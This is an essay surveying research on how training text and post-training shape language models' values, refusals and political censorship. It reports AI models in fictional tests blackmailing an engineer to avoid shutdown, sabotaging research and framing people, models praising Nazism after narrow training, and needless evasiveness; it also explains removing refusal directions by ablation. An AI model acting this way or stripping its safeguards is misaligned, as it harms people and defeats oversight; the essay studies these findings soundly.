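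The change in values was also narrow. The researchers tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion, but these stories had much less effect than documents about high-stakes dilemmas. On a personality test, the models barely differed in traits such as openness and agreeableness. The synthetic documents seem to have taught the models how an AI should act in the kinds of dilemmas safety researchers write about, without changing their general character much.

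### Teaching reasons after pretraining

Anthropic had more success with fiction, in larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct harmful behavior in Claude, the company's chatbot. In fictional workplace tests, some versions had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials on average.

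The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved properly. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving properly, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. One user, for example, has to settle a copyright dispute over something an AI produced. The assistant never has to act in these conversations, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Three million tokens of advice lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like situations had.

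Training on advice also generalised better, and the model trained this way did best overall on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like situations hid the problem more than it solved it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train that way. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are the cleaner comparison.

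The quality of the answers mattered more than the topic. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no advice.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who live up to it. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Blackmail fell from 65% of trials to 19%. The fiction in Tice's experiment had little effect, and these stories may have worked because they narrate how a character reaches a decision. Tice and colleagues also suspect that their models were too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes dilemma.

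Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its later training doesn't cover a situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, so its good behaviour may have been partly tied to the character called Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" Researchers measuring a model's values therefore have to decide which character to question.

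### Where data selection ends and post-training begins

Training on Anthropic's documents combines features of pretraining and post-training. The model learns from them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but it does so after pretraining has ended, and Anthropic chooses the documents to correct a particular behaviour, as it would in post-training. Maini and colleagues did the reverse when they moved refusals into the pretraining text. The Llama experiment with Chinese news and the last rows of Tice's table also involve text introduced late in training.

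A developer who wants a model never to learn something has to remove it from the training text before pretraining, because later documents can only add to what the model has already learned. Text meant to shape a model's values can be added later. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of text about well-behaved AI from half a billion tokens added at the end of pretraining, about a tenth of the amount they had spread through the whole of it. A company or government that wants to change a model's values can therefore start from somebody else's finished base model, for a small fraction of the cost of training its own.

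### Elon Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a much more ambitious plan for Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. A new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", and xAI would then retrain it on the result (Ngo, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*, 2025). Musk said the rewrite would add missing information and delete errors. According to the technology site The Decoder, he had also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", so the plan concerned Grok's outlook as well as its accuracy.

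Over the 4 July holiday, xAI used a quicker method. It changed the standing instructions that Grok receives with every question, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. PolitiFact reported that Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and invoked Hitler. Grok 4 replaced the old model on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI later said it had stopped this. The developer Simon Willison, cited by The Decoder, thinks the most likely cause is that Grok inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult him. If he is right, a model can acquire a political reference point that nobody deliberately put into its data or instructions.

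Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, launched in October 2025. A month earlier, according to Fortune (2025), Musk had said that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, judge what was true, false or missing, and rewrite it accordingly. *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected 883,858 articles within days of the launch to compare the whole site with Wikipedia. It cites an earlier review of 1,800 heavily edited topics, which found Grokipedia's articles highly derivative of Wikipedia's. According to Lawfare, xAI seems to have rewritten the encyclopedia all at once on 14 March 2026. Lawfare's researchers also found no sign that anyone had accepted or rejected readers' corrections in the previous three months.

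Even a very large encyclopedia is a tiny part of a large model's training data. There is no public sign that xAI has released a model trained on a rewritten corpus, though outsiders would struggle to tell, because in July 2025 xAI had not published the documents that other companies use to describe their training data. The plans have since changed, and in August 2026 Musk said that Grok 5 would train on everything SpaceX, his rocket company, had produced in 25 years. Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) ("How powerful can Grok 5 really be?"), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

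The original plan was technically plausible. Maini and colleagues used a model with only eight billion parameters to produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and training on it changed how their models behaved. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that the lack of a common pattern among the errors in their false biology papers was a weakness. A rewriter with one consistent outlook might avoid this problem, but it would repeat its own mistakes in every document it rewrote.

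### Which values, in models of what size

Deleting training text affects a model's values less predictably than its knowledge of specialised facts. Removing discussion of AI improved the choices of Tice's model, while removing everything harmful made Maini's model slightly worse. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues removed a single subject that is often portrayed negatively on the web, while Maini and colleagues probably also removed much of the writing that explains why harmful acts are wrong.

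In the experiments that varied pretraining text from the start, the largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Anthropic's results come from commercial models, but they concern text the company added after pretraining. There is therefore good evidence that chosen documents can change how a model of commercial size behaves, but much less evidence about the effect of its original pretraining text.

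These studies also measured only a few kinds of value: abusive language, willingness to help with harm, and an AI's conduct when its own interests are at stake. Even for these, knowledge and values are hard to separate in a base model. A base model trained on five billion tokens about trustworthy AI may choose the trustworthy option because it predicts that an AI would do so. Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring values because the model has to act, not just choose between two answers. None of the studies tested opinions about governments or protest, so the best controlled evidence on political values is still the Llama experiment with Chinese news, which used a 13-billion-parameter model.

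## What refusal training changes inside a model

Refusal training is applied after pretraining, when the model may already have learned from thousands of accounts of the killings in Beijing. The training could erase that knowledge, or leave it in place and change only the model's reply. It could also unintentionally change how the model judges subjects the training didn't cover.

### How developers teach a refusal

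The simplest method is to train on example answers. The developer collects requests and suitable replies, refusals among them, then adjusts the model to minimise

−log π(reply | request)

where π is the probability the model assigns. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the reply count.

Preference training usually comes next. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe its main forms. The developer supplies two replies to each request and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

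−log σ(β [log (π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log (π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose the chosen reply is a refusal and the rejected one is a factual account. If training makes the refusal ten times more likely than before and the account ten times less likely, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.49. The loss does not depend on whether the model can still give the facts when asked a different question.

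A third method uses reward. The developer trains a second model to score replies the way human raters would. The language model then writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty if the model moves too far from its earlier version.

A model may learn most of its safety behavior from example answers. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them on Google's usual example answers, with no later training stage. On safety tests, these models closely matched the released ones in how often they complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers had not expected this result, and they limit their claim to Gemini.

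Google DeepMind's companion post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the training examples that show an unwanted habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it.

### One direction and a few opening words

In 2024, two findings made refusal look shallow. Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity. To find such a direction, a researcher averages the activity on harmful requests, averages it on harmless ones, and subtracts one from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a vector *v*. Ablation then removes the part of the activity *h* that lies along it:

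h′ = h − (h · v) v

If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), removing the part of *h* along *v* leaves (0, 4). The model loses whatever it represented along the first axis and keeps the rest. Without the refusal direction, the models mostly stopped refusing.

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't" goes on to refuse, but one forced to begin with "Sure, here is" tends to help.

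Both findings fit the idea that refusal training adds a thin layer of behaviour on top of intact knowledge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reviews later work that complicates this idea. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse this", so removing one need not remove the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that political refusals in Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, resist the standard kind of ablation. Cyberey and Evans identified directions in DeepSeek-R1 that suppress the reasoning it writes before it answers, so censorship can begin before the reply.

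### Detection, routing and output

Frank studied political censorship in nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Eight came from four Chinese laboratories and one, Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft. Frank divides what happens after a sensitive question into three stages. In detection, the model's internal activity distinguishes the sensitive subject from others. Routing is the learned link between that subject and a way of responding, such as refusing, answering plainly or giving the Party's version. Output is the response itself. Frank infers routing from experiments and does not claim to have found a component that performs it.

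Showing that a model detects politically sensitive questions is easy but means very little. Frank trained probes on 24 questions about topics such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 matched questions about other topics. The probes separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models, but they also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology. Even when Frank shuffled the "sensitive" and "ordinary" labels, making them meaningless, a probe still scored 100% nearly everywhere in Qwen3-8B.

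The probe was practically guaranteed a perfect score on the questions used to train it, whatever their labels, because Qwen3-8B's activity has 4,096 dimensions and Frank had only 48 questions. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all in a line and each is labelled A or B, a straight line can always separate the As from the Bs. More generally, a flat boundary in *n* dimensions can separate *n* + 1 points under any labelling, provided that they don't line up in some special way.

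For a harder test, Frank trained probes on five of the six sensitive subjects and tried them on the sixth, repeating this for each subject. Their average accuracy at the best point in the network ranged from 94% to 100% across models. The real labels evidently follow a pattern that carries over to new questions, because probes trained on shuffled labels, which have no such pattern, fell to about 50% in a similar test. However, Frank picked the best point after seeing the results. Averaged over a middle stretch of the network that Frank had fixed beforehand, accuracy was 79% for GLM-4 and 83% for Phi-4-mini, and barely changed for most of the other models.

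These held-out scores show that the models represent something the sensitive subjects have in common, but it may partly be China itself, since the matched questions were about other things. Detection also doesn't imply censorship, because Phi-4-mini's best score was 99%. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model that Frank examined separately, also detects the subjects but refuses none of the English questions. A model can even detect a subject without knowing much about it, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did with medicine.

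### Removing the political direction

Ablation is a stronger test than a probe because it intervenes. If a direction merely accompanies censorship, removing it should change nothing. Frank computed a political direction from the difference between sensitive and matched questions and removed it from four models. Human raters then sorted the answers. For GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 (a small version) and Phi-4-mini together, 32 answers per condition came out like this:

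| Type of answer | Unmodified models | Political direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 6 | 4 |
| Invented or otherwise unfounded | 5 | 4 |

No answer in either column replaced the event with a different one. Frank concludes that once the censorship is gone, these models simply answer the question. But 20 of 32 answers were already accurate or partly accurate before the ablation, compared with three quarters after it. The number of fully accurate answers rose by two, which could easily be chance. The models were already answering most of these questions, and one of the models is American, so there wasn't much hidden knowledge for the ablation to uncover.

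Frank also removed directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, to check whether removing any direction would have the same effect. The unmodified Qwen3-8B refused 23.6% of the questions, and none of these controls changed that rate by more than 2.8 points. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1 refused only 4.2%, and one control changed that rate by 4.2 points. In Phi-4-mini, one control changed the refusal rate by more than the original rate itself. The evidence that the political direction is special therefore comes mostly from Qwen3-8B.

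How well a direction removes refusals depends on the questions used to compute it. A direction computed from questions about Tiananmen removed nearly all refusals on that subject, while one computed from eight subjects lowered Qwen3-8B's refusals only to about 18%. Political censorship therefore seems to depend on a set of weaker links, one for each subject, rather than a single switch.

A simpler comparison, between languages, gives better evidence that knowledge survives refusal training. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused 3 of 16 questions in Chinese. Unless its knowledge of these events is confined to English, the model has the facts it withholds in Chinese.

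Frank also asked whether political refusals and ordinary safety refusals use the same mechanism. In four of five models the two directions were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0. In GLM-4 the cosine was 0.93 with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set. Small samples gave misleading results at first. The cosine for Yi was 0.83 with 8 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. Frank writes that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also removes its political censorship, although raters found that the model still refused or evaded more than half of the questions.

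Frank's claim that every laboratory builds its own routing has less support. The political direction from Qwen3-8B was unrelated to the one in GLM-4 (cosine 0.004), and removing the Qwen direction from GLM-4 made almost no difference. But networks that start from different random weights don't share coordinates, so the transfer would probably have failed even if both laboratories had trained their models in exactly the same way.

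### Why Qwen3-8B answered with Pearl Harbor

When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing and began to get history wrong. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the Party in the 1950s.

| Answers from Qwen3-8B | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
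|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Lost the subject altogether | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refused or evaded | 1% | 58% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

So 59% of the answers gave a wrong event or date. The figure in Frank's text is 72%, which roughly fits the table only if it also counts answers that lost the subject.

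Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events along the same direction as the signal to censor them, so removing the signal also removes knowledge such as the fact that they happened in China in 1989. The rival explanation is that the model never knew much about them, because its pretraining data had little on the subject or little that was true. Refusals would then have hidden the model's ignorance, as they could in Rathi and Radford's filtered models, and ablation would have exposed it.

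The answers that name the wrong event support Frank's interpretation. A model with only a vague idea of Tiananmen should still place it in Beijing, since the name appears in travel guides. Confusing it with Pearl Harbor suggests that the ablation destroyed the model's ability to recognize what the question was about. Removing the safety direction never had this effect. The wrong dates are more ambiguous, because a model that gets the name right but the year wrong could have learned too little.

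The rival explanation is still possible, however. Qwen3-8B produced at most a stray accurate answer under either ablation. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that unmodified Qwen3 models frequently state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong, so some of the errors may not come from the ablation at all. Frank gives no matching breakdown for the unmodified model. The 96 answers also combine gentle ablations with some strong enough to make the text incoherent, and that kind of damage could corrupt facts unrelated to censorship. It seems likely that the ablation harmed knowledge the model had, but how much it had is still unclear. Behavioural tests on the intact model would be a better way to find out.

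### From refusing to steering

Most research on censorship in language models counts refusals. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sort replies into complete refusals, partial refusals (in which the model objects and then helps anyway), ordinary answers and failures. They deliberately leave out "soft" censorship such as selective framing, so a fluent answer in the Party's words would not count as a refusal.

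When the China Media Project asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation, the model listed successes in renewable energy, foreign investment and poverty reduction. The project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) points out that Pew Research Center surveys show views of China around the world are broadly negative, though improving.

Frank measured this by having another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (repeats the Party's talking points and denies established facts). The table covers four Alibaba models, each answering 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. The steering score is the average rating of the answers that weren't refusals.

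| Model | Release | Refusals | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

On similar questions about Western countries, every model in the study scored about 1. A model could repeat the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen and then give a neutral history of Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Qwen3.5 is the most censored of the three generations by this measure, but an auditor who counted only refusals would rate it the least censored.

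The evidence for the steering is much stronger than the evidence for the trend. Two people read Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a set of Chinese questions and largely agreed with each other, and the first classed 94% of the answers as propaganda. Qwen3.5's answers were judged only by Gemini, which over-detects political framing. In the ablation experiment, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers evasive in the Party's favour, and a human agreed on only 14 of those. The perfect scores of 5.00 may therefore be too high, but it is unlikely that the answers were actually neutral.

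Qwen3-8B's 25% refusal rate is four answers out of 16. If four refusals were spread at random among the 32 answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, all four would come from Qwen3-8B about one time in twenty. Gemini also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short official scripts, as close to refusals. And the refusal rate rose before it fell. Frank has good reason to be careful with small samples. In a separate screening of 46 models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 refused Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than Western ones when Frank asked eight questions of each kind. With 32 questions, the difference shrank to 9 points, while the difference for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74 points.

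A move from refusing to steering would make sense for the company, since the Chinese standards favour approved answers over blanket refusal.

Frank may well be right that post-training causes the steering, but the experiments don't show it, because Frank never compared a finished model with its own base model. Scripted news in pretraining also slanted Llama's answers, most of all in Chinese, so some of what Frank calls routing could come from the corpus. If a base model already gave the Party's account of Tiananmen, no post-training would be needed to steer its answers. Refusals are easier to attribute to post-training, since text on the open web seldom ends in "I can't discuss this topic", though replies copied from other chatbots sometimes do.

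### Example answers also set opinions

Frank believes that post-training controls how a model uses its knowledge without changing the knowledge. This could be true of facts without being true of values. Bhatia and colleagues tracked when models' opinions changed during post-training. They wrote 550 questions on eleven subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had each model answer every question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o estimated how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the subject. The researchers averaged these estimates over all the questions on a subject and treated the averages as the model's value on it.

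In one study, researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on one of two common sets of example answers, either the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat or the synthetic tasks in Alpaca. Neither set is meant to teach political views. WildChat still made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral about immigration, with most of the change occurring in the first tenth of training. Alpaca made the same model 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral.

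The models seem to have copied the stance of the answers they trained on. Among the relevant answers, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that tended to give noncommittal answers close to refusals. If so, training on cautious answers from one company's model made another company's model evasive about immigration, even though nobody had forbidden it to discuss the topic.

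Standard preference training changed much less. The chosen and rejected replies in the usual datasets tend to differ in length or tone rather than in viewpoint, so they provide little signal favoring one opinion. In one comparison, however, two of the three training methods raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points, well above the "minimal to no" drift that the researchers describe.

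Bhatia and colleagues tested whether preference training can change a model's opinions when the data favors one side. They made 9,453 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive replies were labeled as preferred, DPO made the small Llama model 53 points more supportive of immigration. When the labels were reversed, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because DPO's formula measures every change against the model's starting point. The reward method moved the model by at most two points in either direction, because its penalty kept the model close to the earlier version. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

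This makes the first set of example answers the most efficient place for a censor to install a viewpoint. A pair that contrasts a patriotic account with a critical one could also install it, but probably not a pair that contrasts a polite refusal with a rude one. Bhatia and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, however, so a model that writes neutrally about immigration may have lost its earlier leaning or may have kept it but stopped expressing it.

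### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazi ideology or recommending that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

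In one control experiment, the user in the training data asked for insecure code, say for a class on security, and the same code didn't have this broad effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Another control used models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with such requests but didn't become broadly malicious, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused. Refusal and the rest of a model's conduct can therefore change independently.

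Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model too, so a peculiarity of post-training probably doesn't explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) argues that narrow training strengthens a character the model could already represent. Nadaf gave one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers to read, first with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then with one describing the speaker as cautious. From the difference in the model's internal activity, Nadaf identified a small set of directions, which were similar whether the answers concerned code or one of three other subjects.

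Nadaf then trained the model on narrow bad examples. It gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but none when Nadaf removed those directions throughout training. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without training it on the bad examples, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked learning in general rather than only the spread to other behaviour. The directions came from a model that had already been through post-training, so it is unclear whether pretraining created them. Nadaf also did not reproduce Betley's contrast in intent, since models trained on the educational version of the code misbehaved at least as often as those trained on the plain version. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes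 Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's earlier state matters. The model's activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

Narrow training changes a model's internal activity even where its behaviour looks normal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after such training. The difference reveals the subject of the training, and adding it to the model's activity makes the model write text resembling its training examples. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training changes only the model's replies to forbidden questions.

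How far the effect spreads varies enormously from model to model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the change is

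(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore counts as 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's average may be too high, because the model also became less capable, which can look like worse conduct. Qwen3.8 may be less resistant than it seems, because the training method left much of the network unchanged.

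These changes barely showed up in refusal rates. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest shift, 0.306, but its refusal rate fell by only about four percentage points, and no model's rate moved by more than seven.

These experiments trained models to write bad code or give bad advice, not to censor. If Betley's results carry over, training a model to decline questions about 1989 should have little effect on its other opinions, since a refusal implies little about the speaker beyond caution. Narrative steering, such as training a model to confidently deny a massacre, is more like training it to give bad medical advice, and might make the model less truthful about other governments or about subjects unrelated to politics.

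## How long each effect lasts: further training and distillation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the censorship its developer put in may not last. Since early 2025, several companies have modified Chinese models and reported that political refusals almost disappeared. Others train new models on a Chinese model's answers and hope the new models don't inherit the censorship. Both practices provide some evidence of how durable each kind of censorship is, but few of these companies set out to run a controlled experiment, and their results are easy to misread.

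### Relearning cost

Relearning cost is the amount of further training a model needs before it shows knowledge that someone removed or suppressed. To measure it, a researcher chooses a target score S*, trains the model on some new text and tests it at intervals. If S(n) is the score after n tokens, the relearning cost is the smallest n for which

S(n) ≥ S*

The cost depends on the new text as well as on the model. To compare a filtered model with a refusing one fairly, a researcher has to use models of the same size, because larger models tend to learn a fact from fewer examples. Both models also need the same amount of training by the same method. Most importantly, the researcher has to know whether the new text contains the missing facts. Here are some invented scores on questions about a suppressed event:

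| Invented scores | Before further training | After text without the facts | After text with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | 5% | 75% | 85% |
| Filtered model | 5% | 5% | 60% |

If accurate answers return after training on text that did not contain them, the model already had the knowledge. When the new text supplied the answers, we can't tell whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it for the first time. The 85% in the right-hand column is informative only because we can compare it with a filtered model, which a company modifying somebody else's model almost never has.

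Two experiments from earlier sections come close to the case in the middle column. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but not filtering, and Maini and colleagues weakened their models' refusals by training them on school mathematics. Neither dataset taught the models what they had been withholding.

A researcher can also run the test with only the refusing model, by training it to answer openly about half of the suppressed events and then asking about the other half. If training on honest answers about Tibet leads the model to describe Tiananmen Square accurately, and none of those answers mentioned Tiananmen, the model must have learned about it earlier.

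### Chinese models with the refusals removed

The best-known early release was R1 1776, a 671-billion-parameter model that the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. According to TAAFT's *R1 1776*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Communist Party censors and trained the model on about 40,000 user prompts in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, describes a test of more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. Perplexity also reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning did not get worse.

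Microsoft released its own version of DeepSeek-R1, MAI-DS-R1, two months later. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes about 350,000 training examples on blocked topics. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of 3,300 test prompts in 11 languages, 2.2 times the rate of the original, which implies that DeepSeek-R1 answered about 45%. That is surprisingly high if DeepSeek-R1 had previously blocked these prompts, as the definition of the measure suggests. Perhaps the model blocks the same question on some tries and answers it on others.

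Microsoft tested R1 1776 on the same prompts and found that it answered 99.1% of them. This is the only rate here that doesn't come from the model's maker, though Microsoft is a competitor. Microsoft also had a language model rate the quality of the answers from 0 to 4, and Microsoft's own model scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 lost points because it tends to fill in a template, which gives factual answers that don't always fit the question.

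More than a year later, on 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released a modified Qwen3.8-27B. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Interpretic asked both versions, in Chinese, the 145 political questions from Pan and Xu's study. A language model judged that the original censored 98 of the 113 sensitive questions and the modified version censored 4. Interpretic doesn't name the model that judged the answers or say whether a person checked its judgments.

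A week later the American company Nous Research released another version of the same Qwen model. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) says openly that the aim was to "reinforce Western values". The teacher was Inkling, an American open-weight model. Nous wrote 803 test prompts based on English-language laws, news and research reports. It counted an answer as propaganda if it adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. The judge, a Grok model, had to quote the offending phrase.

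| Release | Starting model | New training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 40,000 prompts | About 45% answered | 99.1% answered |
| MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 350,000 examples on blocked topics, plus 110,000 on safety | About 45% answered | 99.3% answered |
| Interpretic's version | Qwen3.8-27B | None described | 86.7% censored | 3.5% censored |
| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Examples made with Inkling as teacher | 22% propaganda | 0.9% propaganda |

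The last two rows start from the same model, yet the "before" figures are 86.7% and 22%. Interpretic's figure covers only its sensitive questions, asked in Chinese, and counts any answer its judge considered censored. Nous included prompts about education and the environment, and its figure measures propaganda, so an evasive answer that didn't repeat the official line wouldn't count. These rates are useful for comparing a model with its earlier version, but not for ranking the products.

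Microsoft's release also shows that a developer can remove one kind of refusal while adding another. The 110,000 safety examples taught MAI-DS-R1 to decline some requests that DeepSeek-R1 had fulfilled, such as printing the full lyrics of "Piano Man" or explaining how to steal a car. Microsoft reports that, on a standard test of harmful requests, MAI-DS-R1 was less than half as likely to give harmful content as either DeepSeek-R1 or R1 1776.

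### Did the answers come from the model or the new data?

All four releases changed the models' outputs. To tell whether the models had already learned the answers, we need to look at each maker's training data.

We can't tell for R1 1776, because Perplexity trained it on questions about the censored topics together with worked-out reasoning, and those examples probably contained many of the facts that a test of those topics would cover.

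How to interpret Microsoft's case depends on which models wrote the training examples, and Microsoft's two accounts differ. According to its catalogue entry, *MAI-DS-R1*, DeepSeek-R1 generated both the reasoning and the final answers. If so, the facts mostly came from DeepSeek-R1, and the training only made the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. But Hassan and colleagues write that the answers came from DeepSeek-R1 "and internal models", which could have supplied facts that DeepSeek-R1 lacked. The catalogue entry also describes the aim as filling "information gaps", so someone at Microsoft seems to have thought the model lacked some information.

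Interpretic's version looks like the cleanest case, because the company describes only a "targeted weight edit", and an edit that uses no new text about Chinese politics can't teach the model Chinese history. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) makes the same point explicitly about an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the company says it edited without new training data. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct, and its test didn't measure accuracy. After Frank's ablation, Qwen3-8B also stopped refusing, but it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, an error that a count of censored answers would record as a success.

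Arete-27B is more informative because Nous measured facts as well as framing. Each prompt came with two to four facts that a good answer should include. An answer scored 5 if it included them all, lost points for each one it missed, and scored 0 if it included none or contradicted any.

| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Answers with propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
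| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |

Arete closed about 97% of the gap to its teacher on propaganda, but only about 40% of the gap on facts. Even that 40% may not be new knowledge. If all of Qwen's propaganda answers scored 0 on facts, as every answer that contradicted a fact did, then its other 78% averaged 2.32 / 0.78, or about 2.97, which is almost exactly Arete's average. Arete's whole improvement on facts could therefore have come from answering the formerly censored questions about as well as the rest. The assumption is a little too strong, since an answer could state every fact and still count as propaganda because it endorsed the government's conduct.

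I expect Qwen already knew much of this, given how little the fact score rose towards Inkling's. Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped the test, which makes this a rough version of the split-half design. It isn't conclusive, because a teacher's answer to one question about Xinjiang can easily include facts needed to answer another. Training a version of Qwen on Inkling's answers about unrelated subjects would settle whether it already knew them.

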